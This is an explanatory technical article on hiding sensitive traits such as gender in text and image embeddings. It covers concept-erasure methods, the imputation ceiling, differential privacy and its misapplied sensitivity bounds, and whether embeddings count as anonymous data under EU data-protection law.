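A firm doesn't know the exact distribution of its users' embeddings, so it can't design such a rule directly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly edit vectors to stop every nonlinear attacker and keep them useful without knowing in detail how the data was generated. In their worst case, the vector contains the trait in encrypted form. An auditor without the key would find nothing to erase, but an attacker with the key could read the trait from every vector.

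## What if the trait is correlated with the permitted task?

The erasure methods described so far hide a trait from someone who sees only the vectors. But the support firm also wants its contractor to learn things from the vectors, such as whether a complaint is about billing or delivery. If women complain about billing more often than men, the subject of a complaint is a clue to the user's gender.

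The contractor can then guess gender in two ways. One is imputation, which means guessing it from facts the contractor is allowed to know, without using the vector. The other is to use conditional leakage, which is the information about gender in the vector beyond what the permitted label reveals. Erasure can reduce conditional leakage, but the firm can prevent imputation only by withholding the label.

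### What the label gives away by itself

Suppose half of the users are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men write about billing. The rest write about delivery. If the contractor guesses "woman" for every billing complaint and "man" for every delivery complaint, it will be correct for 80% of users.

To get the AUROC, pick a woman and a man at random. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, she wrote about billing and he wrote about delivery, so the guess ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32 they wrote about the same subject, which is a tie and counts half. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In general, if β is the difference between the two groups in the rate of the positive label, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, then

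AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "imputation ceiling" for the best anyone can do at predicting gender from the subject label alone. If the vectors reveal nothing about gender beyond the subject, nobody can exceed this ceiling by using them.

Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced tweets had the same proportions, so someone could have guessed a tweet's race label with 80% accuracy from its sentiment alone. Their attacker, tested on balanced tweets, succeeded through conditional leakage instead.

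Imputation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of how the facts relate to the trait. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict patients' surgical procedures. Their attacker knew everything in a patient's record except ethnicity, and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000. About 28 of 100 random picks would be right. The table shows the average number of correct picks by how many other patients' complete records the attacker had.

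| Records the attacker had | Imputation alone | With the network's predictions | With the activations of its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, access to the network made no difference beyond the margin of error. With 50, imputation did worse than picking at random, and using the activations doubled the number of correct picks. The network had learned from 50,000 patients how ethnicity relates to the rest of a record, and the attacker could use that knowledge.

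*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) therefore distinguishes practical imputation, which uses whatever data an attacker has, from ideal imputation. In its tests, practical imputation beat attacks on a model only when the attacker's data contained the trait in nearly the right proportion. The ceiling of 0.80 assumes ideal imputation, but the contractor could easily reach it because a hundred survey answers are enough to show that women write more about billing.

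An attack can look more dangerous than it is if it isn't compared with imputation. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) discusses an attack that reconstructed individual census records. The attack showed no vulnerability when compared with simply assigning people the majority race or ethnicity.

An unavoidable guess can still be harmful. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call what a task's label reveals its "fundamental leakage" and note that companies rarely explain it to users. In their collection of face photographs, the label "attractive" was correlated with perceived gender, so someone who agreed only to a rating of their looks would also have revealed a clue to their gender.

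### What the vector adds

Suppose each of the firm's vectors has two numbers. One gives the subject, 1 for billing and 0 for delivery, and the other gives gender, 1 for women and 0 for men. LEACE, the smallest edit that makes the two groups' average vectors equal, sets the gender number to 0.5 for everyone and changes the subject number as follows:

| | Billing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 |
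| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The women's average is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the men's is 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.5. A linear probe trained on everyone can therefore do no better than a constant guess. But the contractor knows which complaints are about billing, and among those, 0.7 means a woman and 1.3 means a man. To make the averages equal, LEACE had to lower the women's subject numbers and raise the men's, so men and women now have different numbers within each subject.

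A vector can reveal a trait this way even if it is independent of the trait. He and colleagues use the exclusive-or, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose half of the men and half of the women write about billing, and the rest write about delivery. The vector is a single number, which is 1 for men who write about billing and women who write about delivery, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so no attacker, linear or not, can learn anything about gender from the number alone, but an attacker who also knows the subject can always work out the gender.

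### Why the two kinds of protection conflict

In the two-number example, LEACE protected gender overall but exposed it within each subject. He et al. prove that when the trait and the task are correlated, any linear edit that avoids this also destroys the linear signal for the task.

Let T be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let R be the vector. The covariance Cov(R,T) measures how each number in the vector varies with gender. It is zero exactly when women and men have the same average vector, which is the condition for linear guardedness. The law of total covariance splits it into a part within the subjects and a part between them:

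Cov(R,T) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of complaints that are about billing. Among billing complaints, c₁ is the covariance of vector and gender, ρ₁ is the share of women, and μ₁ is the average vector. The same quantities for delivery complaints are c₀, ρ₀ and μ₀.

If gender is guarded overall, the left side is zero. If it is also guarded within each subject, c₀ and c₁ are zero, so the last term must be zero too. In that term, q(1 − q) isn't zero because both subjects occur, and ρ₁ − ρ₀ isn't zero because women write more about billing, so μ₁ = μ₀. Billing and delivery complaints then have the same average vector, and no linear probe can distinguish them.

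In the example, after LEACE, c₀ and c₁ are both −0.096 and the last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.096. The total is zero only because the gender signal within each subject cancels the gender signal between subjects.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the vectors came from, so it applies to text embeddings as much as to any others.

Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict. Suppose the vectors are independent of gender, both overall and within each subject. Women's vectors are then a mixture of 80% billing vectors and 20% delivery vectors, and men's are the reverse. These mixtures must match, which is possible only if billing and delivery vectors have the same distribution, so the vectors reveal nothing about the subject. This limit also applies to the perfect erasure that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues study in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025).

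Hiding gender completely also limits accuracy on the permitted task. A classifier that uses only vectors independent of gender must predict "billing" equally often for women and men. Because the true rates are 80% and 20%, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. This may partly explain why Akbari and colleagues lost so much more sentiment accuracy when sentiment and dialect were correlated.

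*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that makes the smallest edit to the vectors that brings their covariance with the trait to zero and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged. In one test, the task was to recognise professors' biographies and the trait was gender. When 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, LEACE kept 7% of the task covariance (measured by its squared length), and SPLINCE kept all of it.

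Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either method, because both delete the same direction. But SPLINCE can help if the recipient keeps an old classifier or refits it with a penalty. Even then, it made no clear difference on the full set of 28 professions, which are less strongly tied to gender.

SPLINCE also prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender across the whole dataset while preserving the task signal, so it must leave a gender signal among texts on the same subject. In the example, it would multiply the remaining number by about 1.6. That would restore the original covariance with the subject and widen the gap between women and men who write about the same subject.

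### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues instead give up guarding gender overall. Their method, TC-LEACE, applies LEACE's formula to c₀ and c₁ and keeps the association that comes from the task itself. The firm needs examples labelled with both subject and gender to fit the edit, but can then apply the same edit to every vector without knowing either label. Eid and colleagues had earlier fitted a separate edit for each task class, so the firm would have to predict each vector's class before editing it.

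In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the subject number alone and changes the gender number to 0.8 for every billing complaint and 0.2 for every delivery complaint. The contractor can then learn only as much about gender as the subject reveals.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive trait was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. β is therefore about 0.77, and the imputation ceiling is 0.886. The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Unless stated otherwise, each attacker is the better of a linear and a neural network classifier.

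| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the diagnosis accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE, with about the same conditional leakage. That leakage was still large. After either edit, an attacker with a neural network could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

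LEACE hurt the probe's performance most for patients who had already been treated. Before the edit, a linear probe separated X-rays showing a collapsed lung and a tube from X-rays showing neither with an AUROC of about 0.95. After LEACE, the AUROC fell to about 0.61. Similarly, in the two-number example, the gap between women who write about billing and men who write about delivery shrinks from 1 to 0.4, which is 1 − β.

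The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, although TC-LEACE is meant to stop this attacker. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so each fit had about 100 examples for estimating one of its two directions. When He and colleagues fitted the edits to the vectors they released, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

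They also tested a method that other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray embeddings, which uses each patient's recorded trait to subtract the average difference between the groups. This increased conditional leakage. A neural network attacker's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, another medical model.

Suppose the vectors in the two-number example contained only the subject number and no trace of gender. Subtracting each group's average and adding back the overall average would then introduce gender information, because the number for billing complaints would become 0.7 for women and 1.3 for men.

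The X-ray evidence comes from one pair of labels, so He and colleagues also used photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. Among the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss in linear probes' accuracy in comparisons between the trait groups. Among the third with the weakest correlations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE is therefore worth the extra labels mainly when the trait and the task are strongly correlated.

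All of these experiments used images. The conflict holds for text embeddings too, but the size of the effects may differ.

### Revealing only the label

TC-LEACE protects one named trait. Some researchers have hoped for vectors that reveal the task label and nothing else, by analogy with the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. Stadler and colleagues formalise this by comparing two attackers, one with the label alone and one with the label and the vector. A vector meets their condition at level γ if, for every attribute of the data,

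(success rate with vector and label) / (success rate with label alone) ≤ 2^γ.

They prove that a useful vector can't meet this condition with a small γ if every input could have received any of the labels. If the vector lets the contractor name the subject correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%, a 1.6-fold improvement, then there is some attribute that the contractor can guess correctly at least 1.6 times as often with the vector and the label as with the label alone.

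For example, suppose clerks label the complaints and sometimes make mistakes, and the vector is just a program's guess at the subject. If the program guesses billing and the clerk's label is delivery, the contractor learns that the message read like a billing complaint, which the label didn't reveal. If the text always determines the label, the theorem doesn't apply, and the firm can compute the label itself and send only that, which is also the simplest protection when the contractor needs only the subject.

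The theorem covers every property of a message, including contrived ones that nobody would mind revealing, so it doesn't establish that gender leaks. But in Stadler and colleagues' experiments, the leaks included attributes that people care about. They trained each network to predict one of twelve attributes from face photographs, then tried to infer the others. For example, a network trained to detect smiling made it easier to guess whether the person was white. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own task. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another always took its place, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

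### What a probe at chance leaves undetected

Suppose the support firm erases gender, trains a linear probe on all users' vectors, and gets an AUROC of 0.5. Tests on faces by He and colleagues show that this score doesn't mean gender can no longer be recovered. After LEACE, a linear probe tested on the images used to fit the edit scored exactly 0.5 for every pair and every model, as the mathematics guarantees. On new people, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the model, and neural network attackers scored 0.863 to 0.903.

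Giving the attacker the task label made little difference to the neural networks, so most of what the linear probe missed on faces was nonlinear. The label made more difference to linear attackers. With vectors from CLIP, a widely used image model, a linear attacker given the label scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest correlations.

An attack that beats the ceiling set by imputing the trait from the task label proves conditional leakage, but one that falls short is inconclusive. In their smile test, Eid and colleagues found that an attacker guessed sex with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the task label alone, and concluded that the vectors revealed no more than the task prediction did. The X-ray experiment shows why that doesn't follow. After LEACE, the attack on the vector alone scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, but an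 attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

The same comparison can also make the wrong edit look better. Attackers who had only the vector did better after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), although the two edits leaked about equally among patients with the same diagnosis. The difference came from the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, which TC-LEACE preserves on purpose.

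The support firm's contractor sorts the complaints, so it knows the subject of each one. A probe trained only on the vectors therefore tests an attacker with less information than the contractor that will receive them.

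## Can random noise give a guarantee that erasure does not?

The erasure methods described so far hide a trait only from some attackers. If the firm instead adds enough random noise to each vector, it can prove a limit on how much anyone can learn about any trait. But the same limit applies to what the contractor is supposed to learn.

### Central and local differential privacy

The limit comes from differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006. In its central form, a trusted curator holds everyone's records and adds enough random noise to each published statistic that replacing one person's record would barely change the probability of any result. The local form has no trusted curator, so noise is added to each record before anyone else receives it. In this form, the support firm would add noise to each embedding before sending it to the contractor.

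Let M be the random procedure that turns a text into a noisy vector. M is ε-locally differentially private if, for every two texts x and x′ and every possible output o,

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = o].

With continuous noise, the definition uses probability densities instead of probabilities. If ε is 0, the output does not depend on the text, and protection weakens as ε grows. The definition covers every pair of texts, so when ε is small, an angry message about a bill must produce almost the same distribution of outputs as a polite question about a delivery.

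The simplest example is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Suppose the firm's software reports each complaint as "billing" or "delivery" but deliberately gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. The ratio 0.73/0.27 is about e, so ε is 1. The contractor can't rely on any single report, but it knows the error rate, so with 10,000 reports it can estimate the share of billing complaints to within about two percentage points. Local differential privacy works well for totals like this but badly for sorting individual complaints.

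### A limit for every attacker

Suppose half of the users are women and the contractor receives a noisy vector o. The chance that a woman's message produces o is an average over women's messages, and the chance for men is an average over men's. Each term in the first average is at most e^ε times each term in the second, so the same holds for the averages. The probability that a woman wrote the message is therefore at most

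e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The same limit holds for men, so nobody can guess gender correctly more than 62% of the time at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 or 99.97% at ε = 8.

The guarantee holds whatever classifier or number of labels the attacker uses, because nothing computed from a noisy vector can weaken it. Researchers call this the post-processing property. The firm also doesn't need to know anyone's gender or choose which trait to protect, and the same limit applies to religion and illness.

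An attacker with other information can still guess well. The vector can multiply or divide the odds of a trait by at most e^ε. If the contractor knows the subject of a complaint and can guess gender from it with 80% accuracy, the odds start at 4 to 1. At ε = 1, the vector can move them to between 1.5 and 10.9 to 1. The contractor may become more or less confident but will never change its guess, so its accuracy stays at 80%. If 5% of users belong to a religious minority, a vector with ε = 1 can raise the probability that a particular user belongs to it to at most 12.5%. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* calls this protection plausible deniability, since it doesn't prevent inferences.

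The same limit applies to the contractor's own job of sorting complaints. If half of the complaints are about billing, it can sort at most 73% of all complaints correctly at ε = 1. With four equally common subjects, the limit is 48%. El Zein and Henderson (2026) note in *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* that differential privacy doesn't distinguish between sensitive and harmless information. Nonlinear erasure also reduces task accuracy, but it only has to remove one trait.

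### Private training protects other people

A company may advertise that it trained its language model with differential privacy. The usual method adds noise to the updates during training, which limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person's text. This makes it harder to find out whether someone's record was in the training data. It doesn't protect a user whose message the model reads later, because the finished model computes the vector for that message without noise.

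A model with random weights has seen no training data, so it satisfies the training guarantee with ε = 0, but its vectors can still leak traits. Similarly, training the contractor's probe with differential privacy would protect the hundred people who answered the survey but not the users whose gender the probe predicts.

### Budgets add up

Researchers call ε a privacy budget because each release of data about a person uses some of it. If the firm sends ten vectors from one user, each with ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the set weakens to ε = 5, and the limit on how accurately the contractor can guess the user's gender rises from 62% to 99.3%. The firm draws new noise for each vector, so the contractor can reduce the noise by averaging the vectors, just as a majority vote over many messages reduces a probe's errors.

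The firm could instead divide the privacy budget across messages. To keep the total ε at 0.5 for fifty messages under simple addition, it would have to give each message 0.01, which would make each vector almost pure noise. It could also send one noisy vector per user, but this would lose the details of individual complaints. Privacy loss also adds up across the tokens within a single message. If a firm adds noise separately to the hidden states of 500 tokens, each with ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of 500.

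These sums are worst-case figures, and more careful accounting can reduce them. But a firm that reports an ε should say whether it covers a token, a message or everything a user ever writes.

### Two early mistakes

The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to satisfy the definition for a vector, adds independent random noise with a typical size of Δ/ε to each number. The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest possible difference between two texts' vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. If the Δ used is smaller than this maximum, the guarantee does not hold.

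*ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) encodes a text as a vector, shortens the vector if it is longer than a limit C, adds Laplace noise and turns the result back into text. It sets the sensitivity Δ to 2C, the straight-line distance between opposite points on a sphere of radius C. Habernal (2021) disproved the guarantee in *When differential privacy meets NLP* with a pair of two-number vectors. The vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) are both within the length limit, but they differ by 4C/3 in each number, or 8C/3 in total, which is more than 2C. For a vector of n numbers, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. *ADePT* doesn't give n, but for typical values from 32 to 1,024 the real ε is about 6 to 32 times the claimed one.

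Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, made a different mistake with vectors from BERT. They rescaled each number to lie between 0 and 1 and concluded that the sensitivity Δ was 1, but all the numbers can change at once. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, pointed out that Δ can be as large as the number of dimensions, so the reported ε has to be multiplied by that number. With BERT's 768 dimensions, the claimed ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4, which guarantees practically nothing.

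In Lyu, He and Li's experiments on blog posts, a network that attacked the noisy vectors predicted the writer's age and gender with an average accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 66.1% without noise and 53.0% from always guessing the more common group. Accuracy at sorting the posts into ten topics barely changed, from 97.1% to 96.7%. The topic result is hard to believe, because at the claimed ε of 0.05 the noise on each number has a typical size of 20, while the numbers themselves lie between 0 and 1. Even the two most different vectors possible could then be told apart only about 75% of the time. The experiments may therefore have used less noise than the paper describes.

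### Noise with a correct guarantee

Maheshwari and colleagues corrected the method by rescaling each vector so that the absolute values of its numbers add up to 1. Two such vectors can differ by at most 2 in total, however many numbers they contain. They trained the encoder with the noise in place so it could learn to keep the information needed for the task, then trained a new neural network to predict the trait from the noisy vectors. In some runs they also added an adversary.

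The experiments used the tweets labelled by dialect and the biographies labelled by gender and profession. In this version of the tweets, dialect was correlated with sentiment in the training data but not in the test data. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its first row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| | Sentiment | Dialect attacker | Profession | Gender attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
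| No noise | 72.1 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Noise, ε = 16 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 60.3 |
| Noise, ε = 12 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Noise, ε = 8 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Noise and adversary, ε = 8 | 74.9 | 56.9 | 64.8 | 54.4 |

Noise reduced the dialect attacker's accuracy by 26 points while barely lowering sentiment accuracy. Adversarial training without noise left that attacker at 88.1% accuracy. For the biographies, the noise that brought the gender attacker close to chance also lowered accuracy by 14 points on sorting texts into 28 professions, which takes more information than judging whether a tweet is happy.

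None of the trait figures follow from the guarantee. At ε = 8, the theorem allows an attacker to be right up to 99.97% of the time. The 56% is an experimental result for one kind of attacker, the same type of evidence that supports nonlinear erasure. A meaningful limit for one user, such as 62%, would need an ε of 0.5, one-sixteenth of the smallest value in the table.

More recent methods preserve more task accuracy, but their ε values are no lower. El Zein and Henderson trained a layer on top of BERT to set how much noise to add to each token's vector. The resulting model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for ordinary BERT. Its ε ranged from about 10.7 to 20.9 across tasks, under a looser definition that compares each text with typical texts from the same data, not with every possible text. They didn't test whether an attacker could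 infer a trait.

### The same ε can mean different things

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) uses the accuracy limit in reverse, to measure how much protection a method gives in practice. An attacker sees a privatised text and two candidate originals, and picks the one it came from. If the attacker is right with probability p, the real ε must be at least ln(p/(1 − p)), so 73% accuracy means ε is at least about 1. With 10,000 trials, the test can't show that ε is above about 7.5.

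One study compared six methods that rewrite texts. At ε = 250, one method returned a customer review word for word, while a corrected version of *ADePT* reduced the same review to the single word "debate". The outputs differ mainly because the first method counts ε per token and *ADePT* counts it per sentence. The methods that count per token preserved more of the information a sentiment classifier uses, but gave weaker protection against guessing the reviewer's gender.

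One of their results matters especially for a firm that exports vectors. *ADePT* and a similar method seemed to give nearly perfect protection when the attacker saw only the rewritten text. When the attacker saw the noisy vectors used to produce that text, its success rose with ε until it was close to the highest level the test could detect. Converting the vectors to text had destroyed much of the information that the noise had left.

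Some firms may add noise without calculating an ε. A common approach adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in a vector, which makes standard methods for reconstructing text fail and barely affects other uses. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vectors protected this way. The attacker embeds the same text ten times to estimate the size of the noise to within about 1%, then trains one network to remove the noise, using only noisy vectors, and a second model to reconstruct text from the cleaned ones. The attack's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap in word sequences, was about 154% higher than that of a standard method applied to the same noisy vectors.

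Wang and colleagues didn't test trait inference, but this noise should hinder a probe even less. Over 768 numbers, it moves a vector by about 0.28 in total, which is a lot if the vector has length 1. But along any single direction, including the one a linear probe uses, it moves the vector by only about 0.01.

A fair test has to give the attacker the noise procedure. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) distinguishes static attackers, who train on ordinary texts, from adaptive ones, who first put their training texts through the same procedure. The contractor is automatically adaptive because the survey respondents' vectors contain the same kind of noise as everyone else's.

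### Protection that fades with distance

Because the local form treats every two texts alike, it needs a great deal of noise. Many methods for text therefore use a weaker, distance-based version, also called metric differential privacy. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, define it by

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O],

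where O is any set of outputs and d is the distance between the two inputs, usually the straight-line distance between their embeddings. At ε = 10, two messages whose embeddings are 0.1 apart get the protection of an ordinary ε of 1. Two messages at a distance of 1 get an ε of 10, and an attacker could tell them apart almost every time. If the embeddings have length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the guarantee for any pair is at worst 2ε, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) points out.

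The values of ε are therefore not comparable with those of the ordinary local form. The usual noise for this version has an average length of n/ε for a vector of n numbers. With 768 numbers and ε = 75, which would give almost no protection in the ordinary form, the noise is about ten times as long as an embedding of length 1.

Whether this protects a trait depends on how the trait shows in the text. Suppose every complaint by a woman has a counterpart by a man about the same problem, differing only in style, and the distance d between their embeddings is at most 0.1. Averaging over these pairs gives the earlier limit with ε·d in place of ε, so at ε = 10 nobody could guess gender correctly from one vector more than 73% of the time. If the groups also tend to write about different subjects, or in dialects that the encoder places far apart, d is larger and the limit quickly rises toward 100%.

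Even the favourable case covers only one message. A style that runs through all of a person's writing adds a small difference to each vector, and the exponents for these differences add up. Twenty messages at a distance of 0.1 each give a total exponent of 20, which is too large for a useful limit. This version therefore protects a detail that appears once, such as a drug name, better than it protects a writer's gender.

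Tsai and colleagues try to use noise more efficiently by adding most of it to the numbers in the embedding that depend on sensitive words. The user lists those words, and a small network learns which numbers change when they are deleted from a sentence. But nobody can list every word that reveals a person's style, and the method adds almost no noise to numbers that the network does not identify as sensitive. In the worst case, their bounds allow the protection along those numbers to be a thousand times weaker than uniform noise would give at the same ε. A trait that shows up there would be almost as easy to read as it was before the noise was added.

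## When can a collection of vectors be called anonymous?

Suppose the support firm erases gender from its embeddings, finds that a probe can no longer predict it, and announces that it keeps only anonymous data after thirty days. In the European Union, "anonymous" is a legal term, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Users would therefore lose the right to see their data or have it deleted, and the firm could keep it indefinitely.

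Recital 26, part of the GDPR's introductory text, describes anonymous information as information that doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the firm or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The test is whether people can be identified, so hiding a trait such as gender doesn't make a file anonymous if its account numbers lead back to users. A file that lists each writer's gender can still be anonymous if nobody can work out who the writers are.

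### Recognising someone without a name

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how to apply this test in its July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, data is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person.

The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even if it takes some processing to reveal the link. A probe is a form of processing, so this weakens the argument a firm might make that a list of 1,536 numbers doesn't relate to anyone.

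In the EDPB's sense, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. In one of the draft's examples, several websites send an advertising company a record of the pages each person visits, labelled with a code derived from that person's device. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it can follow each one from site to site and choose adverts for them, so they count as identified. The account numbers in the contractor's file work in much the same way, because they let the contractor collect everything one user wrote.

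The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB warns firms not to rely on a recipient's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change. It accepts contractual promises only as a supplement to technical measures, and doesn't treat them as equivalent to a legal ban. If the contractor could easily hire someone with the skill to identify users, that counts as a means it is reasonably likely to use, even if it lacks the skill itself.

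### The same file in different hands

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recently ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with each commenter's name replaced by a code, and hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The SRB claimed to have anonymised the data, according to the oral pleading of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees EU institutions.

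In *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025), the CJEU rejected the view that coded data is personal for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no realistic way to undo the codes, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the law journal eucrim reports that the Court also ruled against the SRB on the duty to inform people. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the Court judged it from the perspective of the SRB, which could identify the people concerned. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

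The ruling doesn't help the support firm much, because its contractor analyses trends on the firm's behalf. The EDPB then judges whether the data are personal from the client's perspective, for both parties. In its example, an online retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. The support firm can match account numbers to users, so the embeddings are personal data for both it and the contractor, even if every probe fails.

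The answer could change if the firm gave the embeddings to a university that chose its own research questions. The embeddings would remain personal data for the firm, but whether they were personal data for the university would depend on the university's own means of identifying users. If the university was likely to pass the embeddings to someone who could identify the users, it would hold personal data too.

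If the contractor knows who the hundred survey respondents are, their part of the file is not anonymous for the contractor under any interpretation. The EDPB regards a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. Otherwise, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the parts separately.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would write a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR. Under this definition, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said goes beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

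On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on coded data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament hadn't yet agreed on its own position, and final negotiations can't begin until it does. Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition. The current definition therefore still applies, and the proposed change has lost much of its support.

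### Three risks and one probe

In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion listing three risks to check before calling data anonymous: singling out (isolating one person's records), linkability (connecting records about the same person or group) and inference (deducing someone's attribute with significant probability). The 2026 draft keeps all three under new names, as Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* points out, and turns them into criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

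A probe that can't predict gender is evidence about only part of the inference risk:

| Risk | How it could arise in the firm's file | What a gender probe at chance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Only one user has a given vector | Nothing |
| Linkability | Someone matches a vector to a text the user published elsewhere | Nothing |
| Inference | Someone predicts a user's gender, religion or health | That this probe failed to predict gender |

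Embeddings almost always fail the first check. Under the EDPB's criterion, no combination of values in the data may be unique to one person, and the risk grows with the number and detail of the values. Two different messages almost never produce the same 1,536 numbers. LEACE removes one direction to hide gender, but the remaining 1,535 leave each vector practically as unique as before. The firm would then have to show that nobody can use this uniqueness to pick out a real person.

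Linking is a more practical threat. If a user complains about a broken drill to the support firm and, in similar words, on a public forum, anyone who has the file and access to the embedding model can embed the forum post and look for the closest vector. The drill, the fault and the date of purchase all help with the match, and none of them depends on the user's gender. Beková and Alves's attack on rewritten film descriptions worked in a similar way.

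Inference violates the EDPB's criterion only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". A specific inference is about one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and must rely on the data rather than on general knowledge. One way to check this reliance is to remove the person's records, produce the data again and see whether the inference still works. Central differential privacy, the form with a trusted curator, is based on the same comparison.

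The contractor needs a user's embedding to make a guess about that user, but the guess doesn't reveal anything about the hundred survey respondents whose embeddings trained the probe. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a bank learns from anonymised loan records which kinds of customers fail to repay, then applies the pattern to a new applicant. The prediction about the applicant doesn't make the old records personal data, because the applicant was never in them.

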